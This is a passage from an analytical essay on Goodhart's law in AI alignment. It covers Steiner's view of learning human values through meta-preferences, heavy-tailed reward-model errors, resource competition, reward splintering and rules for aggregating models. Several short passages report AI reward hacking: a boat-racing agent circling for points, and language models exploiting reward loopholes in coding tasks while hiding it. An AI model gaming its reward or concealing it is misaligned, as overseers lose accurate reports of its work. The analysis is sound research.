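Steiner gives no formula for the loop, but a toy version shows what can happen. Let *w* be the weight the AI gives to the Sunday remarks, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to the lunchtime ones. Each kind of remark supports trusting remarks of that kind, so in each round the AI squares each weight and rescales them to add up to 1. The new value of *w* is *w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

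| Weight on Sunday remarks | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight initial trust in Sundays | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Slight initial trust in lunchtimes | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Slight initial trust in lunchtimes, plus outside evidence | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

In the first two rows, the AI has the same data about Ana and only its starting point differs. It ends up almost certain that she wants salad in one case and cake in the other. Both results are stable because, in each final model, Ana prefers to be modelled that way. In the third row, the AI also has evidence that favours the Sunday remarks by two to one, whatever its current weights. This reverses the outcome for an AI that starts at 0.40, but one that starts below a third still concludes that Ana wants cake. Better evidence makes more starting points lead to the same answer, but not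 necessarily all of them.

In the talk, Steiner compared a similar process, in which people change themselves in line with their meta-preferences, to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for someone still recognizably human whose preferences are a little more consistent. Or it may run to the ocean, a dull end state that many different agents would reach and that retains little about where any of them began. Steiner wanted to say that near end points are good and distant ones bad, but noted that people sometimes change abruptly, so a single step may carry them a long way. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in the discussion that an end point one jump away might therefore count as close. Steiner replied that how to measure distance was exactly the problem.

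Steiner considers some dependence on the AI's starting point essential. The AI has to begin by treating humans, rather than, say, evolution, as the thing whose values it should learn, and that choice is already much like a meta-preference.

Armstrong's agenda tries to control the loop. It starts from a method that always produces an answer and lets meta-preferences modify that method only in specified ways. It also ranks meta-preferences so that each can affect only those below it. Without this ranking, the wish for a simple moral system could keep strengthening itself, because that wish is itself simple, and the wish for complex values could undermine itself, because it is simple too. A higher-ranked preference does not always override a lower one. For example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person.

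A remaining difficulty is that many people are somewhat inclined to reject any values a machine attributes to them. Armstrong expects that people will almost inevitably answer "no!" when an AI tells them what they really prefer, and suggests involving them in the construction so that they are more willing to accept the result.

It is also unclear where to stop, because people can have preferences about their meta-preferences, and so on without end. Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, compared this to a driver flashing their headlights to tell another driver to check theirs. The signal works because each driver thinks about what the other is thinking, and in practice a few layers of this are enough. Steiner hoped that value learning could also stop early but found the analogy imperfect, because the deeper layers in conversation are simplified parts of the outer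 ones, while each level of meta-preferences seems to require a larger mind that contains the level below. Steiner later favoured treating the higher levels as corrections that quickly become small. The alternative is to look for a fixed point, a model of the person that approves of itself.

Steiner accepts that this is circular. *Goodhart: Endgame* says it is normal for people to want an AI to reason about them in a particular way, "with no deep justification needed". This is reasonable, because an AI could not learn how people want to be modelled from a principle that ignores what they are like. But judging a model by its own standards is a weak test, since both of Ana's end points pass it. The loop can expose a model that a person would reject, but it may leave several that the person would accept, and its designers are still responsible for where it starts.

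### Have true values returned under another name?

If meta-preferences decide which models are acceptable, they may seem to serve the same purpose as the *V* that Steiner discarded, because one could run the loop to its end and call the result the person's true values. Steiner concedes something close to this in a discussion with another researcher, saying that one can evaluate any satisfactory value-learning process as if it assigned people true values, given some background model of the world.

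The resemblance is only partial because, unlike a true utility function, Steiner's meta-preferences cover only some questions, can conflict with one another, and depend on a model just as other preferences do. They may also be sparse. One participant in a related online discussion doubted that most people have preferences beyond about two levels, and thought that people usually settle unexpected clashes between their values far more by feeling and social influence than by principle. If so, the loop has few preferences to use at the higher levels, and more depends on the designers' choices.

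In a comment on Armstrong's agenda, Steiner argued that once designers have chosen a model and a learning procedure, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong agreed and said this was one reason for describing the utility function as something to construct rather than learn.

A moral realist, who thinks there are facts about what is good, can accept everything about the loop except this conclusion. On the realist's view, the models of Ana disagree because each is imperfect evidence about one fact, so the AI should treat the disagreement as ordinary uncertainty. It should update the probability of each model as evidence comes in and average their verdicts, weighted by those probabilities. Steiner agrees that this would be the right procedure if one model were true and nobody knew which. But he thinks choosing among models means refining the standards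 for a good model of a person, and that there is no hidden right answer to find.

Defenders of idealized preferences reach a similar position without relying on moral facts. Their best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. A reader of Steiner's first post suggested using this as *V*. Steiner replied that it isn't a utility function and "is mostly poetry".

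That reply is too quick, because even a vague proposal can pick out one answer if reflection leads to the same conclusion from every reasonable starting point. In that case the realist, the idealizer and Steiner would recommend much the same AI, and their disagreement would matter far less to engineers. But if Ana's reflections lead her to salad when they begin on a Sunday and to cake when they begin at lunch, "what she would want on reflection" has no single answer until someone specifies how she should reflect. Nobody has shown whether real people's reflections typically converge or diverge in this way. Steiner challenges anyone who has a procedure for finding true values to state how it models humans, justify that choice, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. If the procedure gave the same verdicts as those alternatives, that would be evidence for the realist.

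Armstrong also makes a practical argument that it would be dangerous for an AI project to rely on a theory that says there is a unique set of values to discover, because such theories provide no effective method for discovering it. Armstrong thinks realists and anti-realists can begin in almost the same way, since realists have views about what would count as a failure of realism, and anti-realists still want to simplify and organize their moral intuitions. A person who believes in moral facts may also want an AI to treat their conflicting intuitions as evidence about those facts. An AI that follows meta-preferences would then have a reason to use the realist's method for that person, even if its designers were not realists.

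### Wentworth's search for exact concepts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agrees in *Why Agent Foundations?* that rough proxies fail under strong optimization, but he draws a different lesson from Goodhart's law. He concludes that researchers need mathematical formulations precise enough to survive it, and he calls such a formulation a True Name.

The main example is electronic equipment that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary still extracts information from more complicated statistical patterns. Suppose an internal signal takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the leaked signal is its square. The correlation is zero, yet a leaked 0 reveals that the internal value was 0. If the designers instead ensure zero mutual information, which measures every statistical dependence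 between two signals, the adversary can learn nothing from the leak however hard they try. Goodhart's law can therefore be avoided, at least when someone finds the right concept.

Wentworth wants a True Name for human values only "insofar as such a thing exists". A formal "pointer" to human values, a procedure that produces the right values without anyone having to write them down, might work instead. The True Name of a substitute such as "do what I mean" might also work.

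Steiner replied in the comments that even the pointer is likely to be messy. Steiner's own sorting of intuitions into real values and mere biases isn't tidy, and Steiner saw no reason to expect it to follow a clean rule. Looking for true values also encourages researchers to try to remove all ambiguity, or to search for a single understandable model of humans from which the values follow.

Wentworth asked for evidence, arguing that most things look messy until someone finds the right way to describe them. What makes a nail valuable is fairly complicated, yet competitive markets and reputation systems reliably lead to good nails, and both have clean mathematical descriptions. Steiner answered that a nail factory's revenue tracks quality only in conditions close to today's, and stops doing so if the owner becomes too clever or the economy too irrational. Wentworth objected that the pointer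 was the market together with the reputation system, not the revenue, and that people can use the mathematics of markets to work out when that pointer will fail.

Another commenter agreed with Steiner because the question is partly about what an AI ought to do. The AI can't simply satisfy someone's present preferences, since they conflict and may involve things that don't exist, such as ghosts. It also can't do whatever the person will approve of afterwards, since that would reward brainwashing. Any better rule has to draw on people's views about how value learning should work, which come from a lifetime of experience and are also messy.

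Wentworth's example shows that exact concepts are possible, but it is an easier case than human values. The designers knew they wanted the adversary to learn nothing, and they could prove that zero mutual information achieved this. With Ana, the models disagree about what success would be, so there is no agreed target for a formula to match. There may still be a simple formula for the revision loop itself. Steiner grants that a good recipe for fitting values to a person would be simple compared with all the information in that person's brain. Finding one would be a large step forward, and designers could use it to learn when the loop breaks down, but the loop would still need a starting point.

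### Whether the process should end in a utility function

Armstrong agrees with Steiner that human preferences are inconsistent and incomplete, but wants to turn them into a utility function anyway for the sake of stability. An AI that can modify itself may change a goal system with internal conflicts, and Armstrong thinks utility functions survive self-modification much better than other systems do. Armstrong also expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather build a stable synthesis deliberately than let an unstable one keep changing until it settles.

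For example, suppose an AI acts only when two models of a person both approve. One proposal is worth 3 under the first model and −1 under the second, and another has these values reversed. The AI rejects both proposals, although accepting both would add 2 under each model. If it expects many such pairs, it has a reason to switch to maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the two models, which is a utility function.

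But the argument doesn't determine the weights, since many different weighted sums are stable, and so is the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Stability may support the form that Armstrong wants without showing that any particular utility function represents the person. The argument also assumes that the two models' values can be put on a common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions this, arguing that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning no common measure ranks them against each other. It also disputes that expected utility theory is the right standard for how people or AI systems ought to choose. Steiner would rather get better at working with models of preferences that aren't utility functions.

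Armstrong also acknowledges that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and that a fixed utility function leaves little room for it. Letting values keep changing would sacrifice some efficiency, so Armstrong suggests treating continued moral learning as something people may value enough to accept that loss.

### One person with many conflicting preferences

A commenter on *Models Modeling Models* proposed a simpler way to put Steiner's whole argument, replacing models of a person that disagree in unfamiliar situations with the person's own preferences. A person has many preferences, and they don't always agree, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to kill one person to save several, the commenter's preference against killing conflicts with their preference for saving lives. The commenter called this a subagent view,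 in which a mind consists of several smaller agents with their own goals.

Steiner accepted the rephrasing but preferred to keep talking about models, because people with very different theories all say that humans have preferences. Steiner has in mind something like 10,000 models that mostly overlap, and thought the word "subagent" wrongly suggests a couple of dozen mostly separate agents that bargain with one another. One can also describe a thermostat in several ways, and reconciling the descriptions involves no negotiation inside the thermostat. Similarly, Steiner doesn't resolve the trolley problem by having two inner parties agree to take turns, each pushing the lever its own way.

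The commenter thought Steiner had missed the point, which was only that two kinds of research have parallel structures. Some people study how an AI should model what humans want, while others, including the commenter, study the mechanisms that produce human motivation. Steiner still didn't find the parallel very deep. Ruben Bloom had raised a similar idea after Steiner's earlier talk, suggesting that part of a smoker likes smoking and another part doesn't. Steiner could imagine a parliament in which each part's share of the votes gradually changes, but doubted this would capture sudden changes in a person. Bloom expected either description to work.

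The commenter's version works for the trolley problem, where a single model can include both preferences. It works less well for Ana, because the weak-willed and over-dutiful models each imply that one of her choices is a mistake. Saying that one part of her wants cake and another wants salad adds a third model, in which neither choice is a mistake. That model may be the best of the three, but an AI would need a reason to prefer it, and Ana might not want anyone to see her that way.

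### What remains undefined

Steiner's account is not yet precise enough to program. When a reader asked whether the sequence formalized the idea of modelling people as they want to be modelled, Steiner said no, because a formula would only contain placeholders for the hard parts. One placeholder would measure how agent-shaped a model is, given some rule for reading preferences off it. A measure that is too loose admits models in which people want to obey the laws of physics, or want whatever they happen to do, while one that demands too much consistency may exclude everyone. *Learning (meta-)preferences* notes that some human irrationality, such as procrastination, does not easily fit the pattern of true preferences plus noise.

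It is also unclear how an AI should use what it learns about meta-preferences to change how it models people. Steiner observed that language models are good at stating meta-preferences but have difficulty using a written description of how a person wants to be modelled to re-evaluate how they model that person. An AI that plans with an explicit model of the world, including itself, could connect such preferences to its actions more easily, but it would be harder to ensure that it reliably learned any human preferences.

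The other placeholder would compare plans across ontologies, which are ways of dividing the world into things and events. The problem already arises with Steiner's own pleasures, because one model counts evenings of dancing, the other counts moments of sweetness, and neither provides a way to convert between them. The gap between an AI's concepts and human ones may be much larger. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner considered training an AI on sensory data together with human text, in the hope that words would then pick out the concepts people have in mind. Steiner expected this to fail in the limit of large resources, because training for accurate prediction would push the AI toward lower-level descriptions of the world, and its concepts would then no longer apply to new cases as people intend. Without a way to translate between such descriptions, an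 AI may be unable to tell whether two models of a person disagree about a plan or are evaluating different things.

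## How optimization drives acceptable models apart

Two acceptable models of a person can agree about almost everything in that person's daily life and still disagree about an unusual plan. Steiner uses the term "domain of validity" for the range of situations in which the acceptable models roughly agree about what the person values. Steiner also considers a simpler definition, in which each model comes with a warning about where it fails, such as a note that Newtonian mechanics fails above a tenth of the speed of light. Such warnings suit people's limited brains but are clumsy in abstract arguments.

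The domain has no sharp boundary. The further a situation lies outside it, the more the models disagree and the less Steiner trusts them. The models have to agree about values, because two models can predict the same behaviour and assign it opposite values. For example, the weak-willed and over-dutiful models both predict that Ana will take cake at the counter, but they disagree about whether she wants it. Her choice between salad and cake is therefore outside the domain, even if she makes it often. A choice between lunch and poison is inside it, because both models rank salad and cake above poison.

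Familiarity is only a rough guide to where acceptable models agree. It helps because an acceptable model has to fit what the person has done and be a description the person accepts, and both tests mostly concern situations the person has met. Nothing forces the models to agree in other situations, and nothing confines an AI that searches for high scores under one model to the situations where they agree.

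### The four mechanisms without a true target

Steiner restates Goodhart's law by replacing the proxy with "one model" and true values with "other reasonable models", especially the models people find obvious when they talk about what they want. Applying the same substitutions to Garrabrant's four mechanisms reconstructs Steiner's list, but not its wording.

Without a true utility function, regressional Goodhart means that choosing the option with the highest score under one model also selects for that model's peculiarities, so the option will predictably score lower under the other models.

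In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores under one model occur in unusual states, where models that used to agree may disagree. The railway junction in the paper by Cross and colleagues fits this description if both value functions are models of the same people. The functions disagree only about the crash, which one of them values most, so a maximizer of that function picks it. People would reject that function as a model of their values, so it isn't acceptable. But they would discover this only by checking the setting that causes the crash, and nobody can check every state of a large world.

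Causal Goodhart arises when an AI changes something that matters in one model without changing what matters in the others. Suppose a mother follows her son's marks closely, and one model says she wants him to get good marks while another says she wants him to learn. The models agree as long as he gets better marks by learning more, but they disagree if an AI alters the marks. Steiner adds a related case in which one model is a more detailed version of another, and an AI can change the details without changing anything in the coarser model.

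Past agreement between the models is weak evidence about such actions, because nobody had taken them before. The conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* makes the general point that a correlation between a metric and its target doesn't establish whether raising the metric will keep improving the target as optimization pressure increases. It proposes using causal models of feedback systems, such as the governor that regulates a steam engine, to find out. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, also treats causality as a central question in formalizing the law.

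In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims exploits the difference between models. For example, if a shopping assistant models its user as wanting whatever they look at longest, a seller who knows this can design pages that are hard to look away from. The assistant then recommends the seller's product, which may be worthless under every other model of the user.

### Noise that does no harm

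These restatements describe ways that scores can diverge, but divergence doesn't always mean something has gone wrong. Suppose that model 1 gives each option a score of *a* + *e*₁ and model 2 gives it *a* + *e*₂. The models share *a*, while *e*₁ is specific to model 1 and *e*₂ to model 2. All three are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An AI compares *n* options and picks the one that scores highest under model 1.

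As with a noisy proxy, on average half of any score under model 1 comes from the shared part *a*. The selection does not affect *e*₂, so the expected score under model 2 is half that under model 1.

| Options compared | Expected score under model 1 | Expected score under model 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Both scores grow without limit, and so does the gap between them. Someone who cared only about model 2 would still want the AI to search harder, even though it chooses by model 1. Neither model is the true one, and if the AI chose by model 2 instead, the two scores would swap. So a widening gap between acceptable models doesn't by itself show that optimization has gone too far.

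Steiner treats the regressional and extremal mechanisms as simplifications of the same mathematics. The regressional version assumes that the noise has convenient properties. In this example, those properties are that extreme errors are very rare and that errors are as large for good options as for bad ones. Optimization can fail when either property is missing.

### Heavy tails and uneven errors

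Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the case where extreme errors are more common. Their proxy is the sum of a true utility and an independent error, and they select every option whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than this, and the true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true utility of the selected options returns to the average over all options as the threshold rises without limit. If the error instead has a light enough tail, and true utility has no upper limit, the average true utility of the selected options grows without limit.

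The proofs treat true utility as just another random quantity, so the results also apply to two models, with the shared part *a* in place of true utility and *e*₁ as the error. Since *e*₂ averages zero, the expected score under model 2 is the expected value of *a*.

In the normal case, an option is most likely to reach a score of 10 under model 1 by getting 5 from each part, because a single value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. Options that score at least 10 under model 1 average about 5.1 under model 2. If the chance of *e*₁ exceeding *x* instead falls in proportion to 1/*x*³, a score of 10 almost always comes from one huge error and an ordinary *a*, and the average under model 2 is only about 0.3. Raising the threshold to 100 increases the average to about 50 in the normal case but reduces it to about 0.03 in the heavy-tailed one.

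With heavy tails, an AI that follows model 1 finds options that score extremely high under that model but are ordinary under model 2. These options are no worse than ones picked at random, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for this result. People do lose the benefit that a moderate search would have brought.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the scores from two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random word fragments and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one set of random sequences gave an ambiguous result. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

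Researchers have repeatedly seen true quality fall when they optimize against reward models, although optimization should keep helping if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. They give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but are larger for some options than for others. In a version with two models, *a* is again standard normal, and the error in model 1 has a standard deviation of 2 for middling options, where *a* lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The two models might agree about very good and very bad work but differ about ordinary work.

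| Options selected | Average score under model 2 |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| At least 1 under model 1 | 0.74 |
| At least 2 under model 1 | 0.57 |
| At least 3 under model 1 | 0.34 |

Mild selection helps under both models. Stricter selection fills the top ranks with middling options whose errors happened to favor them, because there are far more middling options than excellent ones. The average under model 2 then falls by more than half. At much higher thresholds it slowly rises again toward 1. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but their assumptions lead to 1, since the middling options with the most favorable errors tend to be the better ones. Their point still holds, because the average levels off, whereas with independent normal errors it would keep rising without limit.

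### Competition for resources

Optimization can also make models disagree when there is no noise, because resources are limited. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model of this that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. Their model describes a state of the world as a list of features, such as the amount of happiness and beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible level, increasing any feature uses resources, and total resource use must stay within a budget. The proxy increases with every feature it includes and does not depend on the rest.

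Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every feature omitted from the proxy is at its lowest level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, reducing it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Using those resources to increase a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so it could not already have been as high as possible.

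Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. A state is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20, so each further unit of a feature uses up twice as much of this limit as the last. Suppose the person values only happiness according to model 1, and the sum of happiness and beauty according to model 2. The AI follows model 1 and starts with 3 units of each feature.

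| Stage | Happiness (model 1's score) | Beauty | Sum (model 2's score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| After using up spare resources | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| After trading some beauty for happiness | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Happiness at its highest | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the AI can increase happiness without reducing beauty, so both scores rise. Once the spare resources are gone, each further gain in happiness reduces beauty by a larger amount. The last quarter of a unit of happiness reduces beauty by two units. An observer who watched only the early stages would conclude that the models agreed about what the AI was doing.

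Acceptable models usually leave something out, because a model is acceptable only if it predicts well for its size, and a compact description of a person can't include everything. In the example of Steiner's two pleasures, the model that describes a day in activities omits the taste of sugar, and the model that describes it in sensations omits dancing. Optimizing for either model takes resources from the pleasure it omits.

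Leaving something out doesn't guarantee harm, however. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that under a further mathematical condition, optimizing the proxy eventually does arbitrarily large harm. Neth objects that the harm depends on how far the ignored features can fall. If the AI in the example starts with 2 units of each feature, neglecting beauty completely still raises the sum from 4 to 4.25, so the person is better off under model 2. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimization can still go wrong when things can get only so bad.

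Neth's replacement is a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some ignored feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimization must then end in a state worse than the starting state. The condition holds when the AI starts with 3 units of each, because under model 2 a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25 and the starting state is worth 6. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible states contain more than the minimum of at least one ignored feature. In that case, maximizing the proxy never reaches a best state, though it may still improve on the starting state.

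Of the harmful mechanisms, this one depends least on a true utility function. Neth writes about true utility but shows that Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states from better to worse, which may even be incomplete. When the ordering comes from model 2, nobody has to put the two models' scores on a common scale, which is often impossible for acceptable models. The result describes where optimization ends but not how soon the decline begins. It also assumes that the optimizer controls every feature, and Neth notes that a lack of control might prevent the worst outcome.

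### Splintering

Optimization can also break the regularities that made the models agree. Armstrong calls this splintering. Features that used to occur together stop doing so, and a concept or reward built on them is no longer well defined. *Reward splintering for AI design* uses happiness as its main example. Happy people tend to smile, to say in surveys that they are happy, and to have certain chemicals in their brains. They are also living creatures with continuous memories, but nobody thinks to mention this because it is always true. "Happiness" is a label for this bundle of features.

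The features in this bundle can easily occur separately. Someone whose face muscles are frozen can be happy without smiling, and a short computer program can print "I am happy" forever. Whether people who cannot form new memories can be happy is a matter of judgement. The post counts them as capable of happiness but gives the program a separate label. A dictionary could draw the boundary in either place without hurting anyone, but the choice matters for an AI that tries to increase happiness, because excluding a group from the definition would leave the AI free to sacrifice that group's happiness to other goals.

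In the post's example, people click a button after each conversation with an AI to say whether they were happy or disappointed, and the AI's reward depends on the click. The AI later learns to recognize smiles and finds that in its past data, smiling and clicking "happy" almost always went together. The reward might be about clicks or about smiles, but the difference doesn't matter yet because raising one raises the other. Then the AI meets people who smile and leave before the survey, and bored people who click at random. The best action now depends on which interpretation the AI uses, so the reward has splintered.

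In this case the models diverge because the AI has seen more of the world. The AI's own actions can also make them diverge. The post gives the example of an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker and receives reward for enforcing the law. The law is fixed during training, but once the AI is powerful enough to influence legislation, it can change the law it is supposed to enforce, and "enforce the law" no longer has one clear meaning. The post suggests extra caution in such cases.

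Armstrong lists Goodhart's law among several problems that splintering explains. A measure that used to match the desired behaviour stops matching it. But learning more does not always make splintering worse. The police AI might learn that its designers reward both happy citizens and law enforcement because they approve of both. It could then use their approval as a guide when the two conflict.

The post also proposes a way for an AI to detect that its reward has splintered. The AI keeps several reward functions that fit its labelled examples and gives each a weight, which is higher for functions that fit better and are simpler. The weights add up to 1. Let *B*(*R*) be the best expected score the AI could achieve if it cared only about the reward *R*. For two rewards with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the measure is

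*D* = *w*₁*B*(*R*₁) + *w*₂*B*(*R*₂) − *B*(*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂).

The first two terms give the weighted sum of the highest values each reward could reach on its own. The last term is the highest value the AI can reach for the weighted mix.

*D* is never negative. The plan that is best for the mix scores at most *B*(*R*₁) under *R*₁ and at most *B*(*R*₂) under *R*₂, because those are the best scores any plan can get. Its score under the mix, which is the last term of *D*, therefore cannot exceed the sum of the first two terms. *D* is zero exactly when that plan is also best for each reward that has any weight. The same argument works for any number of rewards.

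Suppose there are three plans and the rewards have equal weights.

| Plan | *R*₁ | *R*₂ | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the first reward | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Serve the second reward | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each reward could reach 10 on its own, so the weighted sum of these maximums is 10. The compromise gives the mix its best score, 6, so *D* is 4.

In the post, the AI concludes that significant splintering has occurred once *D* reaches a threshold. Setting that threshold is difficult because *D* measures how much is lost by compromising, which may have little to do with danger. In the harmless example with normal errors, *D* rises from about 0.3 with 10 options to about 0.6 with 1,000, even though more search improves both scores. *D* also depends on which plans exist. Adding a plan that scores 10 under both rewards would reduce *D* to zero, however much the rewards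 disagreed about everything else.

The result also depends on the units. If someone multiplies every score under *R*₁ by 10, *D* becomes 5 and the mix favours the plan that serves only *R*₁, although nothing about the person has changed. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity cannot exclude absurd readings of a person, so someone has to remove those from the list before the AI calculates anything.

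### Failures under every acceptable model

In the best-known cases of Goodhart's law, the acceptable models of a person all agree, so there is no need to measure disagreement. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring in, the dolphins may learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces. In every acceptable model of the trainers, they want a clean pool. *Goodhart: Endgame* mentions that the trainers could inspect the whole pool before giving a reward, which is simple but laborious.

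Similarly, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The AI learned to steer the boat in a circle, repeatedly collecting the same three bonus items while the boat crashed and caught fire, and it never finished the race. The programmers chose this reward, but a model in which they wanted the AI to win the race and misjudged what it would do explains far more of their behaviour than one in which they wanted this result.

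Training on the score worked well in another game, Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. The score there isn't a perfect measure either, because bricks further back earn more points and the AI aims for them even when a person would rather finish quickly. But the game is so small that it offers no way to score highly while playing badly, so harder optimization produces a better player.

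Neth points to evidence that language models also exploit loopholes in the reward for coding and problem-solving tasks, and hide it. Under any description of themselves that they would accept, people who give an AI a task don't want it to cheat.

These failures, like the school test, fit either account of Goodhart's law, but a harder case separates the accounts. Suppose technicians could scan someone's brain, destroying it in the process, and run a copy on a computer. In one model the person wants their thoughts and projects to continue, which the copy achieves, while in another they want to stay alive, and the scan kills them. The models predict the same behaviour today because no ordinary situation satisfies one wish without the other. The person's own opinion may depend on which arguments they happened to hear first.

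An AI that optimized hard under the first model might scan everyone. On the older account, this is either right or wrong, and nobody knows which. Under relative Goodhart, the AI is at fault whichever view of copies someone takes, because it acted on one reading of people when the result is bad under other acceptable readings. *Goodhart: Endgame* also counts it as bad behaviour to push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. That failure is hard to express as a low value of *V*, because *V* would have to keep assigning values after the people it describes no longer had preferences.

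### Does the new account predict anything different?

A sceptic can reply that Steiner has only changed the labels. Kwa and colleagues' theorems and the resource argument hold unchanged whether we call the second function "true utility" or "another model". Steiner presents this as a strength because it preserves the old arguments, but it also means that the new account adds nothing to the mathematics.

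*All I know is Goodhart* considers a factory meant to make nails, where the proxy is the number of pieces of metal. It compares the number of nails with a strange alternative goal, twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails. Suppose an AI takes the factory from 100 pieces, all of them nails, to 1,000 pieces, none of them nails. The number of nails falls from 100 to 0, but the strange goal rises from 100 to 2,000. The proxy is the average of the two goals, so it is equally inaccurate for both, yet maximizing it eliminates the nails while greatly increasing the strange goal.

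People who invoke Goodhart's law assume that the real goal resembles nails. An imperfect proxy is alarming only given this kind of background knowledge about what humans want. In Steiner's version, this knowledge is the test a model must pass to be acceptable, and the strange goal would fail it. This makes the argument clearer without changing its predictions.

The two accounts do differ on how evidence would affect Armstrong's measure, *D*. Decision theorists know the same formula as the expected value of perfect information. If one reward is true and the weights are probabilities, a *D* of 4 means that learning the true reward before acting would raise the AI's expected reward by 4. As the AI gathered relevant evidence, the weight would move to the true reward and *D* would fall toward zero. If Steiner is right, *D* will level off above zero in some situations, however much the AI learns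 about the person, because there is nothing further to find out.

This is a real difference in prediction, but it is hard to test. If *D* stayed high, a believer in true values could say that the decisive evidence was unavailable, as it is to anyone who can observe only behaviour. If *D* fell to zero, that wouldn't settle the matter either, because an AI that keeps revising its model of Ana can become certain that she wants salad or certain that she wants cake, depending on where it began, and *D* is zero in both cases. The better test is whether AIs with different starting points reach the same answer, but nobody has run it on a real person.

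The accounts also differ over whether an outcome could be bad if every acceptable model approves of it. Steiner has no further standard by which it could be bad, whereas a believer in *V* can still worry that all the models are wrong. This difference matters less in practice, because an AI will hold only a few of the acceptable models, and models built from the same data are likely to have the same blind spots. Both sides therefore have reason to distrust agreement among those few.

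Even supporters of the sequence sometimes draw advice from it that someone who believes in true values could also follow. Steiner returned to it in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, and a reader who also endorsed it concluded that an AI should study human values as scientists study any inexact subject, with cautious, Bayesian experiments.

The sharpest practical disagreement is over the strange states where models diverge. Someone who believes in *V* can think that some of these states are wonderful and that an AI should gather evidence until it knows which. *Goodhart: Endgame* denies that there is an "indescribable heavenworld" among them and says that human preferences break down there, which is bad. The absence of true values doesn't by itself support that judgment, because without them no fact makes such a world either good or bad. Steiner avoids these states because of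 a meta-preference that one model's high rating shouldn't decide the matter when other reasonable models give no clear answer. Someone without that meta-preference would need a different reason to avoid them.

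## Combining several models into one decision

An AI with ten acceptable models of a person still has to choose one plan. An aggregation rule combines the models' evaluations into a single choice, and when the models disagree, different rules can lead to different plans.

In Steiner's example, an AI searches for the best possible meal using ten models of what someone likes to eat. Nine of the models rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. Suppose the only alternative is an ordinary meal that all ten rate at 7.

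| Rule | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Median | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 7 | Ordinary |

The mean counts every point equally, whichever model awards it, so one model with inflated scores can outweigh the other nine. This can happen even when the tenth model has less than an equal share of the weight. If its weight is *w* and the other nine share the rest, the strange meal averages 2 + 998*w*, which is more than 7 once *w* exceeds about half a percent.

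The minimum rule scores each meal by its lowest rating. This stops the tenth model from getting the strange meal chosen on its own, but it lets any single model rule out a meal by rating it very low. For example, a model that rates all familiar food at −1,000 would rule out the ordinary meal.

The median is barely affected by a few extreme ratings, which is sensible only if those ratings are mistakes. Suppose a third dish contains nuts. Nine models rate it at 8, and the tenth, the only one that includes the person's allergy, rates it at −1,000. The median is 8, so the AI serves the dish.

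Subtracting the standard deviation of the ratings (their spread around the mean) from their mean penalizes disagreement between models, but it penalizes unexpectedly high ratings as much as low ones. The strange meal scores −197.6, although no model rates it below 2. A stale cracker that all ten models rate at 1 would score higher, at 1, even though every model rates the strange meal above it.

### Putting the models on a common scale

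An obvious response is that no meal deserves 1,000 out of 10, so the AI should first put all the models on the same scale. Suppose the worst possible meal scores 0 under every model, while the best scores 10 under the first nine and 1,000 under the tenth. Dividing each rating by its model's highest possible rating puts every rating between 0 and 1.

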